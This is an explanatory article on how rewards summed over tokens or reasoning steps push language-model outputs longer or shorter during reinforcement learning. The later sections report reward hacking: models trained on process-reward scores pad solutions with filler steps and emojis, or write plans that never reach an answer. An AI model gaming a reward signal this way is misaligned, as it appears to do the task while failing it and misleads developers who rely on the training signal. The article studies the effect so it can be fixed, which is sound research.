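# How rewards summed over tokens or reasoning steps change the length of language model outputs

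## Dense rewards and the return they add up to

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Reinforcement learning trains the model on text it has written itself. The model writes an answer, a person or program scores its quality with a number called the reward, and an optimisation algorithm changes the model's weights to make answers with high rewards more probable. Developers first used this method on language models mainly to make chat assistants more helpful, and now also use it for mathematics, programming and long tasks with tools.

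In the simplest setup, an answer receives one reward, at its end. Some developers instead score every reasoning step or even every token, and the training algorithm adds up the scores. The sum depends on both the quality and the number of the scored pieces, and the number grows with the length of the answer. Training can therefore make answers longer or shorter for reasons unrelated to their quality. Most of the vocabulary for explaining this effect comes from older work on games and robots.

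### Writing as a sequence of decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent starts in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the usual way to apply these terms to text generation. The state $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$ is the prompt $x$ together with all tokens written before position $t$. The action is the next token, $y_t$. The state and action fully determine the new state, which is the old text with the new token added. The *policy*, $\pi_\theta$, is the language model with weights $\theta$, which gives a probability to every possible next token.

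One of the possible tokens is the *end token*, which stops the output. According to *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025), an output finishes when the model emits this token or when the output reaches the *generation limit*, the maximum number of tokens that the developer allows. At every position, the model assigns some probability to stopping and the rest to continuing. Training shifts that probability as it shifts any other, so the number of tokens $T$ depends on the policy.

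*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses CartPole, a standard exercise, as an illustration. A cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright, and the agent earns 1 for every time step before the pole falls. The total reward therefore measures how long the agent lasted, which is what the designer wanted, but length alone is not the goal when a language model answers a question.

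### From single rewards to the advantage

An *outcome reward* is a single reward for the finished output. Every token before the last one earns zero:

$$r_t = 0 \ \text{ for } t<T, \qquad r_T = R(x,y).$$

On math problems, $R$ is typically 1 if an automatic checker accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. A *dense reward* $r_t = r(x, y_{\le t})$ can be nonzero at many positions $t$ within one output.

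The *return* is the sum of all rewards that an output collects, and it is what training maximises on average:

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t .$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. Work on language models usually sets $\gamma = 1$, which means no discounting. Lambert explains that the reward belongs to the whole response, so the algorithm should treat every token as part of the same action. Discounting is also awkward for long outputs because, at $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that arrives 1,000 tokens later keeps only about 0.004 per cent of its value. With $\gamma = 1$ and an outcome reward, the return is the final reward, as *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) notes in its account of training on AI feedback. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1, its return is therefore 1 whether it is ten tokens long or ten thousand.

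A token cannot affect rewards that came before it. Algorithms therefore credit each token with its *reward-to-go*, the part of the return from that position onward:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i .$$

Whether a given reward-to-go is good news depends on what the model usually gets. A 1 on a problem that the model nearly always solves carries little information. For this reason training subtracts a *baseline* $b_t$, an estimate of the typical reward-to-go, and calls the remainder the *advantage*:

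$$b_t \approx \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t], \qquad \hat{A}_t = G_t - b_t .$$

A positive advantage makes the token more probable in that context, and a negative one makes it less probable. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, commonly uses a second network to estimate the baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, needs no second network because it samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each one with the group. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula $\hat{A}_i = (r_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the advantage is about $+1.73$ for each correct answer and about $-0.58$ for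 each wrong one.

### Scoring a solution step by step

The best-known source of dense rewards for reasoning is the *process reward model* (PRM), a second model that takes a partial solution and scores its latest step, usually for correctness. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the training as ordinary classification, in which the PRM learns to predict the label for step $k$ from the question and the solution up to that step.

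Some labels come from people, and the standard example is PRM800K, a dataset of human judgements on steps in mathematical solutions. *DeepSeekMath* puts the share of wrong labels in PRM800K at roughly 20 per cent. Other labels come from sampling. Gao and colleagues had a language model complete each partial solution eight times and labelled the step correct if any completion reached the right answer. Human annotators judge whether the reasoning so far is sound, and sampling estimates whether it can still lead to the right answer, but neither method measures whether the solution needed the step. Pan and colleagues cite work suggesting that the soundness of a step and its potential to lead to the right answer can vary independently.

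A step is not a natural unit, either. According to Gao and colleagues, developers find the boundaries with hand-written rules, a strict output format or special tokens. Pan and colleagues point out that fixed markers such as "Step 1" can miss the places where the model makes its real decisions. They describe two alternatives, which are to start a new step where the model has low confidence in its next token, or to prompt a language model to divide the text into coherent units. The rule matters because the model being trained writes the text that the rule divides. With a simple marker, the same derivation can count as two steps or six, depending on how the model lays it out.

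Since the training algorithm works on tokens, the developer must then attach each step score to a token. The usual choice is the last token of the step. If step $k$ ends at position $\tau_k$ and has score $R_k$, then

$$r_t = R_k \ \text{ if } t = \tau_k, \qquad r_t = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose a solution has three steps of 40, 25 and 60 tokens, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 placed on the last token of each step (tokens 40, 65 and 125). Without discounting, the return from the step scores is 2.1. The reward-to-go is 2.1 for every token in the first step, 1.2 in the second and 0.4 in the third. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) restates a version of GRPO for step scores that works in much the same way. This version first normalises all step scores across the group of answers, then computes each token's advantage as the sum of the normalised scores for all steps that end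 at or after that token.

*PAMT* (2026), a method for machine translation, instead divides each step's reward evenly over the step's tokens, so the total stays the same however many tokens the step has. This avoids the bias of copying the full score onto every token, which would multiply the total by the step's length. Under either placement, with $\gamma = 1$, the step scores contribute $R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_K$ to the return, one term for each of the $K$ steps.

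### The common objective

Developers seldom train on step scores alone. Gao and colleagues write out the usual combination, which in the notation used here is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k \;+\; \mathrm{Correct}(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\ \right].$$

The sum contains the dense rewards, weighted by $\alpha$, and $\mathrm{Correct}(x,y)$ is the outcome reward. The remaining term is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It compares the model being trained with a frozen reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model before this stage of training, and lowers the objective as the two diverge. Lambert's reason for the penalty is that a reward at best approximates what the developer wants, so a model that changes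 too much while optimizing it can get worse at the real task.

In their experiments with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, Gao and colleagues gave step scores a weight of 1 and correctness a weight of 5, with $\beta = 0.1$. Since their PRM gives at most 1 per step, a correct final answer earned as much reward as five steps with top scores. However, an output could earn the correctness reward only once, while the number of scored steps was capped only by the generation limit.

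The KL term is also a sum, although the formula hides it. The probability of an output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} .$$

Each token thus gets its own small reward or penalty, even in training without a PRM. On-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores every token a student model writes, uses rewards of the same form.

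### Why developers want dense rewards

The main motive for dense rewards is *credit assignment*, which means working out which of many decisions caused a result. A single reward gives little information about any one token, and outputs have become very long. Zhang (2026) surveys the subject in *From Reasoning to Agentic* and puts typical outputs at about 500 tokens for school-level mathematics and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. Agents, which work over many turns with tools such as a browser or a code editor, routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. When such a run fails because of one bad tool call in the third turn, an outcome reward penalises dozens of sound actions along with the mistake.

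An outcome reward also cannot rank answers that are all correct or all wrong. A wrong solution with one mistake at the end receives 0, as does one that makes no sense throughout. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) gives this limitation as a reason for adding step scores. If every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, the outcome reward makes all the advantages zero and the group contributes no reward signal, but step scores can still distinguish the answers.

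The other motive for dense rewards is faster learning. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) note in *Stop Summation* that sparse rewards may make learning inefficient as responses grow longer, and that dense rewards have supported stable training in games and robotics. There is some early evidence for language models too. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO with step scores did better than GRPO with outcome rewards on two benchmarks, but the comparison used a 1.3-billion-parameter model, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

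The case for dense rewards is weaker in practice than in theory. Cheng and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a prominent 2025 reasoning model, listed PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* reports that interest in process rewards fell after methods with outcome rewards produced strong results, and that PRMs have limited accuracy and can be exploited. Zhang concedes that giving every token the same advantage is crude but works for shorter outputs. Zhang also cautions that a PRM's score is only a proxy for a step's causal contribution unless someone has checked it against what happens when the step changes. Still, Zhang counts 56 methods for credit assignment in language models between January 2024 and July 2026, 31 of them for agents or mixed settings, where a single reward at the end is least informative.

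### Three places where length can enter

Researchers use "length bias" for effects with different causes. The one discussed here comes from summing rewards. It requires rewards at more than one point in the output, and it can arise even when every score is accurate, because a longer output collects more scores.

A reward model can also favour long text when no rewards are summed. Lambert lists length bias among the unexpected difficulties of training on human preferences, and Gao and colleagues list attempts to fix it, including length penalties and reward models that separate length from quality. If a reward model gives a wordy answer 0.8 and an equally good short one 0.6, training will favour wordiness even though each answer receives only one score. A PRM can have this bias too, which then compounds the effect of summing rewards over steps.

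The way the training loss is averaged changes how strongly each token moves the weights, even with a single outcome reward, but it doesn't change the return of any output. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens within each answer before averaging across answers, so each token in a long answer counts for less. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this reinforces short correct answers more strongly than long ones and penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones. *DAPO* (2025) averages over all tokens in the group instead, but Huang and colleagues show that the balance between correct and wrong answers then depends on their relative lengths.

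## Why a sum rewards or punishes length

Suppose a developer adds the same constant $c$ to the score of every step. The new scores contain no new information about quality, since every step has gained the same amount, but the return still changes, by $c$ for each of the $K$ steps:

$$G' = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (R_k + c) = G + cK .$$

If every possible output has the same number of steps, adding a constant to each step's reward changes every total by the same amount, so the best output stays the best. According to *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), adding a constant is harmless when all paths from a given state are equally long, but it can change which behaviour is best when some paths end sooner. Text generation falls into the second case because the model can choose the end token at any step.

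For two outputs $A$ and $B$, the difference in return becomes

$$G'_A - G'_B = (G_A - G_B) + c\,(K_A - K_B).$$

If $A$ is better but shorter, a large enough positive $c$ puts $B$ ahead. If $A$ is better but longer, a large enough negative $c$ puts $B$ ahead. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) describes the two extremes, in which subtracting enough from every reward makes it best to finish as quickly as possible and adding enough makes it best to avoid finishing.

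The average step score affects length just as $c$ does, even if nobody adds a constant on purpose, because the sum of $K$ scores with average $\bar R$ is $K\bar R$. With quality held fixed, each further step raises the sum if the average is positive and lowers it if the average is negative. This incentive to write more or less is called *length pressure*. Its direction depends on where zero falls on the scoring scale. A PRM with scores from 0 to 1 and another with scores from −1 to 0 can rank every step identically and still push output length in opposite directions.

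### A worked example

Suppose every step scores 0.9 and a correct final answer adds 5, the weight that Gao and colleagues gave to correctness. A correct solution in 5 steps then earns $5 \times 0.9 + 5 = 9.5$, while a wrong solution in 20 steps earns $20 \times 0.9 = 18$. The wrong solution would still earn 17.1 if it contained one faulty step and the PRM correctly gave that step a 0.

If we subtract 1.2 from every score, each step adds −0.3 to the total. A correct 20-step solution then gets $5 - 6 = -1$, and a wrong one-step answer gets −0.3. The wrong answer again has the higher total, this time because it is short.

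| Output | Each step earns 0.9 | Each step earns 0 | Each step costs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 5 steps | 9.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Correct, 20 steps | 23 | 5 | −1 |
| Wrong, 1 step | 0.9 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Wrong, 20 steps | 18 | 0 | −6 |

Dividing the value of a correct answer by the size of the step reward gives the number of steps worth as much as a correct answer. If a correct answer is worth 5 and each step adds 0.9, that number is $5/0.9 \approx 5.6$, so a wrong output with six extra steps scores higher than a correct one. If each step instead subtracts 0.3, the number is $5/0.3 \approx 16.7$, so a wrong output scores higher if it is 17 steps shorter. A larger reward for correctness raises the number of steps needed, but length can still outweigh correctness. With a reward of 50 and 0.9 per step, a wrong output needs 56 extra steps to score higher, and a long output can contain that many.

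Whether steps are rewarded or penalized, the output with the highest return in the table is correct. When each step adds 0.9, that output is the correct solution in 20 steps, so a model can raise its return by padding correct solutions without losing accuracy. When each step subtracts 0.3, it is the correct solution in 5 steps, which is probably what the developer wanted. The penalty becomes harmful on problems that need so many steps that a quick wrong answer gets a higher return than a correct solution.

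A model rarely knows for certain whether its answer is right, so the choice at the end of a step is usually a gamble. Let $p$ be the chance of a correct answer if the model stops now, and $p'$ the chance if it writes one more step and then stops. The extra step changes the expected return by

$$c + 5\,(p' - p).$$

At $c = 0.9$, the step increases the return unless it lowers the chance of a correct answer by more than 18 percentage points. At $c = -0.3$, it increases the return only if it raises that chance by more than 6 points. At that value, a check that raises the chance from 90 to 95 per cent would reduce the return, so training would discourage it.

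### What a baseline leaves behind

Training algorithms subtract a baseline before they update the model, and it's tempting to think that this takes care of the constant. It would if every output contained the constant once, but each output contains it $K$ times. Suppose a GRPO-style algorithm adds up the step scores of each answer and subtracts the group's average total. What remains for answer $i$, before any rescaling, is

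$$G'_i - \overline{G'} = (G_i - \overline{G}) + c\,(K_i - \overline{K}),$$

where a bar marks the average over the group. The constant now multiplies the difference between the answer's own length and the average length.

If a group contains only the correct 5-step solution and the wrong 20-step one from the example, with 0.9 per step, the average length is 12.5 steps. Correctness contributes $5 - 2.5 = +2.5$ to the short solution's total, but length contributes $0.9 \times (5 - 12.5) = -6.75$, so the total is −4.25. The wrong solution gets +4.25. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into −1 and +1, so the update makes the correct solution less probable and the wrong one more probable.

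The term vanishes only when all the answers in a group are equally long. Otherwise, answers can keep getting longer, because each update favours those that are longer than average and so raises the average for the next group. PPO's baseline doesn't solve the problem either. Its estimate of the reward-to-go includes $c$ times the expected number of remaining steps, so subtracting it leaves $c$ times the difference between the actual and expected numbers.

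The step-score version of GRPO normalises the scores before adding them up, so a constant added to every score cancels. Length still affects the sum, because each additional step raises it if the step scores above the group's average and lowers it if the step scores below. Subtracting the average is itself a constant shift, by $-\bar R$, and De Asis and colleagues warn about this operation. Reinforcement learning researchers call it reward centring and use it to speed up learning in tasks that never end, where it preserves the ranking of policies. In tasks that do end, the shift in the return depends on how many steps remain, so centring can change which policy is best.

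### What discounting limits

A discount factor below 1 does put a ceiling on the profit from endless steps. If every step earns $r$ and the discount applies once per step, then

$$r + \gamma r + \gamma^2 r + \dots = \frac{r}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted sum can approach but not exceed 90, the reward for 18 correct answers. Each additional step adds less than the one before but still increases the sum.

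The discount must be steep to make finishing worthwhile. Suppose the model can either collect the 5 for a correct answer now or write one more step and collect it then. Waiting earns $\gamma(0.9 + 5)$ instead of 5, so finishing now is better only if $\gamma < 5/5.9$, or about 0.85. But at $\gamma = 0.8$, a correct answer on the twentieth step adds only about 0.07 to the return instead of 5, so the model has hardly any reason to solve a problem that takes 20 steps.

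Milder discounts also favour finishing early, but less strongly. Discounting therefore weakens the incentive to lengthen outputs with positively scored steps, partly by adding an incentive to finish early. At the usual $\gamma = 1$, neither effect occurs, and only the generation limit caps the sum.

### The zero after the end

The calculations so far have assumed that the model earns no further reward after it stops. This convention is why the sign of the step rewards matters so much.

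*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the usual form of the convention. An *episode*, which is one run of a task, ends when the agent enters an *absorbing state*, a state that leads only back to itself and gives a reward of 0 each time. These zeros don't change the sum, but they fix the value of the end token, because the alternative to writing another step is always a reward of 0 from then on. Ending is therefore the worst option if the available steps earn more than zero on average, and the best if they earn less.

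Sometimes the designer wants the sum to reward length, as in the pole-balancing exercise CartPole. It becomes a problem when nobody chose the reward's zero point with its effect on stopping in mind, which can happen when rewards are learned from human comparisons. In a common method, people see two fragments of behaviour and say which they prefer. The developer then fits a reward function, assuming that people tend to prefer the fragment with the larger sum of rewards. If the fragments are equally long, adding a constant to every reward changes both sums equally, so the predicted choices stay the same. The comparisons therefore can't determine the constant, and its fitted value is arbitrary.

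*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains that, for a closely related kind of learned function, the arbitrary constant can determine whether ending is desirable in tasks of varying length. The paper suggests continuing each finished episode with transitions from the absorbing state to itself, all with a reward of 0, to give the learned scale a fixed reference point. It also suggests that researchers may commonly force every task to a fixed length partly because they got poor results without such transitions.

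### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known example of an agent that gains reward by not reaching its goal comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. They report, in a passage quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no punishment on the rest.

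Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Every move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 points for each move to the right. A move to the right now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this often enough collects more than any fixed reward at the goal.

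Some of the rewards in this loop are negative, but their total is positive, so the agent gains reward each time it repeats the loop. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) attributes such failures to bonuses that are not a difference in "potential", a rating attached to each state.

### Survival and termination bias

Research on imitation learning offers a cleaner test, because it has used the same source of information to produce rewards of either sign. In imitation learning an agent learns a task from recordings of an expert. One popular method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a classifier called a discriminator to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. Its output $D$ is the estimated probability that an action came from the expert. The agent then earns more for actions with a higher $D$, but researchers have converted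 $D$ into a reward in several ways:

$$r_{+} = -\log(1-D), \qquad r_{-} = \log D, \qquad r_{\pm} = \log D - \log(1-D).$$

All three rise with $D$, so they rank actions in the same order, with those most like the expert's highest. But $r_{+}$ is never negative, $r_{-}$ is never positive, and $r_{\pm}$ can be either. When the discriminator rates an action as equally likely to be the expert's or not ($D = 0.5$), the rewards are about 0.69, −0.69 and 0, respectively.

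Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed that the choice can matter more than the expert's demonstration. With $r_{+}$, an agent can benefit from looping near the places the expert visited without completing the task. In their example, the expert goes from a first position to a second and then to the goal. An agent that goes back once from the second position to the first earns almost nothing for that move, which the expert never made, but collects the reward for the opening move twice. With their values and $\gamma = 0.99$, the direct route earns about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06.

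In their most telling experiment, they froze an untrained discriminator at $D = 0.5$, so that every action received the same positive reward and the return depended only on the number of steps. They then trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls into a bad pose. The constant reward was enough to teach the agent to stay upright, and it reached a score of around 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, without seeing any demonstrations. Success on such tasks is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward contains anything useful.

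Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, use the names *survival bias* for the pull of positive rewards towards staying in the task and *termination bias* for the pull of negative rewards towards leaving it. They also work out how much discounting would be needed to stop an agent from looping. Imagine a perfect discriminator that gives $R$ for every expert action and 0 for every other action. One step before the goal, the agent can finish and earn $R$, or it can alternate forever between a useless move and an expert one. Measured from that moment, the alternation earns

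$$\gamma R + \gamma^3 R + \gamma^5 R + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\,R .$$

This is at least as large as $R$ whenever $\gamma \ge 0.618$. At the common value of $\gamma = 0.99$, it is about 50 times as large.

They then trained agents in five small grid worlds in which the expert always reached a goal. Agents trained with $r_{+}$ succeeded in 3 per cent of trials in the simplest world and never in the other four, and their episodes ran to the time limit in all five. Agents trained with $r_{-}$ succeeded every time in the two worlds where reaching the goal was the only way to end an episode. In the simpler of these two, an agent with a constant negative reward and no expert data also succeeded every time, because completing the task was the quickest way to end the episode.

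The other three worlds also had wrong exits. In one of them, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. The agent with the constant negative reward learned to open the nearest door, which was red in 25 or 38 per cent of trials (two figures are reported). With a trained discriminator, $r_{-}$ succeeded in 83 to 93 per cent of trials across the three worlds and $r_{\pm}$ in 91 to 97 per cent. Both agents had mostly learned to choose the right exit, but the difference between them is in the direction we would expect from termination bias. The averages come from only three training runs per setting, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable.

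A reward that can take both signs can still favor longer or shorter episodes, because its average can be far from zero. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that an untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so early in training $D$ is low and $r_{\pm}$ is mostly negative. Agents often learn to end the episode before they have learned anything else. The pressure on length can therefore change in size and even direction during training, although the reward formula stays the same.

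Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight reward formulas on six simulated robots, and the results fit this account. On a scale where 1 is roughly the expert's level, $r_{+}$ scored between 0.91 and 1.10 on all six. Both $r_{-}$ and $r_{\pm}$ scored close to 0 on the walking and hopping robots Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, but about as well as $r_{+}$ on HalfCheetah and Reacher. In the standard versions of these simulations, HalfCheetah and Reacher run for a fixed number of steps, while the other robots' episodes end when the robot falls. The sign of the reward made almost no difference where the agent could not shorten the episode, as the derivation predicts.

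A positive constant can also be too large for a task that rewards survival, as one of Wang's formulas shows. Agents trained with the reward $D$, which lies between 0 and 1, scored 1.01 on Hopper and 1.08 on Walker2d, while those trained with $e^{D}$, which lies between 1 and about 2.7, scored only 0.56 and 0.24. Wang suggests that $e^{D}$ damages learning early on because the agent receives at least 1 per step even when its behaviour looks nothing like the expert's.

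### Giving the finished state a reward

If the trouble comes from fixing the reward after the end at zero while learning all the others, an obvious answer is to learn that one too. Kostrikov and colleagues did this by adding the absorbing state to the recordings of both the expert and the agent, with a marker that identifies it. The discriminator then learns how expert-like it is to have finished, and the agent receives a reward $r_{\text{end}}$ for every step after the end. The return from the last action becomes

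$$r_T + \gamma r_{\text{end}} + \gamma^2 r_{\text{end}} + \dots = r_T + \frac{\gamma\, r_{\text{end}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

A constant $c$ added to every reward now also applies to the steps after the episode ends. An episode of $T$ steps gains $c(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$ before it ends and $c\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$ afterwards. These sum to $c/(1-\gamma)$ for every $T$, so adding the constant no longer rewards or punishes length.

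The method worked on two tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible. With $r_{+}$ and the usual reward of zero after the episode ended, the agent failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, but it soon imitated the demonstrators when the reward for the finished state was learned. Training was much less stable with the short formula on the right-hand side above than when the algorithm estimated the value of the absorbing state step by step.

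Jena and colleagues object that a single finished state can't distinguish between good and bad endings. In their four-door world, their own version of the method opened the red door in only 26 per cent of trials, about what random choice would achieve. The objection also applies to text, because a model uses the same end token after a correct proof and after giving up. Assigning a value to finishing can therefore correct the length pressure, but it can't replace the reward for a correct answer.

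When $\gamma = 1$, as is usual for language models, the rewards after the end have an infinite sum. De Asis and colleagues meet the same problem with reward centring. For $\gamma < 1$, they subtract $b$ from each reward except the last and $b/(1-\gamma)$ from the last, which makes the total shift equal for all lengths. At $\gamma = 1$, this would mean dividing by zero, so they derive an alternative form that subtracts $b$ only once, at the end.

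With a generation limit there is another way to keep the sum finite. Suppose the limit is $H$ steps, and let every unused step earn $r_{\text{end}}$. The step scores and the payments for unused steps then add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k + (H-K)\,r_{\text{end}} = H\,r_{\text{end}} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} (R_k - r_{\text{end}}).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every output, so giving a reward of $r_{\text{end}}$ for each unused step has the same effect as subtracting $r_{\text{end}}$ from the score of each step taken. In the worked example, with $H = 20$ and $r_{\text{end}} = 0.9$, a correct solution gets a total of 23 whether it takes 5 steps or 20, and a wrong one gets 18 at any length. Setting $r_{\text{end}}$ to 0 brings back the original problem, and setting it to 1.2 gives the penalty of 0.3 per step.

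## Positive step scores and padded solutions

The calculations above predict that a language model trained on a sum of positive step scores will write more steps, whether or not the steps help. Gao and colleagues observed this in October 2024, when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, with PPO on math problems. One run used only the correctness reward. Another added the score of an outcome reward model, which estimates from the finished solution whether its answer is right. Others added a PRM's score for every step.

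The table shows accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, while sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

| Reward in training | Greedy (%) | Sampling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correctness | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Correctness + outcome reward model | 30.57 | 27.12 |
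| Correctness + PRM scores, epoch 1 | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Correctness + normalised PRM scores, epoch 2 | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Correctness + normalised PRM scores, epoch 5 | 12.36 | 12.84 |

With the raw PRM scores, the number of steps and the length of the outputs rose sharply. In the first of five epochs (passes through the training problems), greedy accuracy fell to 11.16 per cent, less than half the model's accuracy before any training. It fell further in later epochs.

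The run with the outcome reward model is a control. Gao and colleagues built both reward models from the same base model, but the outcome model scores each solution only once. Its run had about the same accuracy and output length as training on correctness alone, so adding a learned scorer does not by itself make outputs longer. The control is imperfect because the two reward models were trained on different labels and the outcome model estimates correctness, which the correctness reward already measures exactly.

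### A return of 146.42

Gao and colleagues show one output from the run with raw PRM scores. The problem asks for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, ... The output begins with five steps that read like headings, such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", and the PRM scores them between 0.93 and 0.98. Much later, some steps contain only a single word or emoji. An emoji scores 0.20, "ready" 0.12 and "nothing" 0.13. The return for the whole output is 146.42.

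Each step can earn at most 1 and a correct answer earns 5, so the output must have at least 142 steps. The five headings account for only 4.78 of the total. A correct five-step solution with 0.9 per step earns 9.5, so the model could gain far more from adding steps than from solving the problem.

The scores for "ready" and "nothing" are sensible for ranking steps, since they are far below the scores of the steps at the start, but they do harm because they are above zero. At an average score of 0.15, 34 filler steps add more reward than a correct answer. If the developer had rescaled the same scores to run from −1 to 1, each of these three steps would have scored between −0.76 and −0.60, and the model would have gained reward by leaving them out.

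The headings would still earn 0.86 to 0.96 each on the new scale, although they contain no mathematics, probably because of the labels used to train the PRM. Those labels came from sampled continuations, and a model can still solve the problem after an empty heading, so the heading can easily get a positive label. A PRM trained on such labels learns to give harmless steps, including headings, high scores.

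Normalising the scores delayed the loss of accuracy. Gao and colleagues tried the standard normalisation from *DeepSeekMath*, and after two epochs the model was nearly as accurate as the one trained on correctness alone. Accuracy dropped sharply from the third epoch and ended at about 12 per cent. The favourable result in *DeepSeekMath* for GRPO with step scores may therefore depend on how long training ran, though the two papers used different algorithms and models. Gao and colleagues describe the later decline as instability, so padding may not be the only cause.

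### Planning without solving

In April 2025, Cheng and colleagues reported a faster failure with a larger model and a better PRM. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems, using a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K. On ProcessBench, which tests how well a PRM finds the first error in a solution, their PRM scored 57.5, slightly above the previous best of 56.5 reported by the benchmark's developers. It could also give wrong steps negative scores, so a long, bad solution did not automatically earn a high total.

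Training on the sum of the scores nevertheless collapsed at training step 25, after the model had written about 12,800 answers. By step 80 its average accuracy on five mathematical benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 per cent before training to around 30 per cent. Training still collapsed at step 25 when a reward for correct answers was added on a tenth of the problems.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the cause with a nine-step solution from training. The model thinks about the problem in the first three steps, then tries to solve it and makes mistakes in the last six. The right-hand column gives the reward-to-go. The example omits the baseline, the KL penalty and discounting.

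| Step | Type | PRM score | Reward-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 |
| 2 | Thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 |
| 3 | Thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 4 | Solving | 0.90 | −0.17 |
| 5 | Solving | −0.53 | −1.07 |
| 6 | Solving | 0.70 | −0.54 |
| 7 | Solving | −0.70 | −1.24 |
| 8 | Solving | −0.22 | −0.54 |
| 9 | Solving | −0.32 | −0.32 |

The three thinking steps add 2.71 to the total reward and the six solving steps subtract 0.17, so this failed solution still receives 2.54. The model would have received slightly more by stopping after step 3. The update makes all three thinking steps more probable and all six solving steps less probable, including steps 4 and 6, which the PRM scored highly.

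After enough such updates, the model writes plans that it never carries out. Cheng and colleagues call this "only thinking, not solving". In one of their examples, the model has to add the reciprocals of $\cos^2 10^\circ$, $\sin^2 20^\circ$ and $\sin^2 40^\circ$, which sum to 12. Its answer has seven steps, each with a heading, that name useful trigonometric identities and explain how to use them. The last step is an instruction to add the results, and the answer never gives a final number.

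Changing one thing at a time in the table separates the two causes. If each step received only its own score, steps 4 and 6 would have positive values of 0.90 and 0.70. Adding the later scores makes both values negative because the steps come before mistakes. This is sometimes right, since a step that looks sound can lead to a dead end. But a model that often makes calculation mistakes will learn from these sums to avoid starting calculations.

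If the PRM had given the thinking steps 0 instead of high scores, each would have had a reward-to-go of −0.17, and the update would have made all nine steps less probable. A plan is easy to get right because it commits the model to very little, so a PRM that scores correctness will tend to score it highly. The three thinking steps averaged about 0.9, so six more planning steps at that score would earn 5.4. Six perfect solving steps could earn at most slightly more, and any mistake would lose much of that. A correct answer earned only 1, about as much as one planning step, and this reward applied to only a tenth of the problems.

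Subtracting a constant from every score would not have fixed this case. If we subtract 0.9, planning earns about nothing, but the six solving steps lose 5.57 in total. The model would no longer gain from writing extra plans, but it would still score higher by planning and stopping than by attempting this solution. The step scores of a correct solution would sum to roughly zero, so the small correctness reward would be the only incentive to attempt one.

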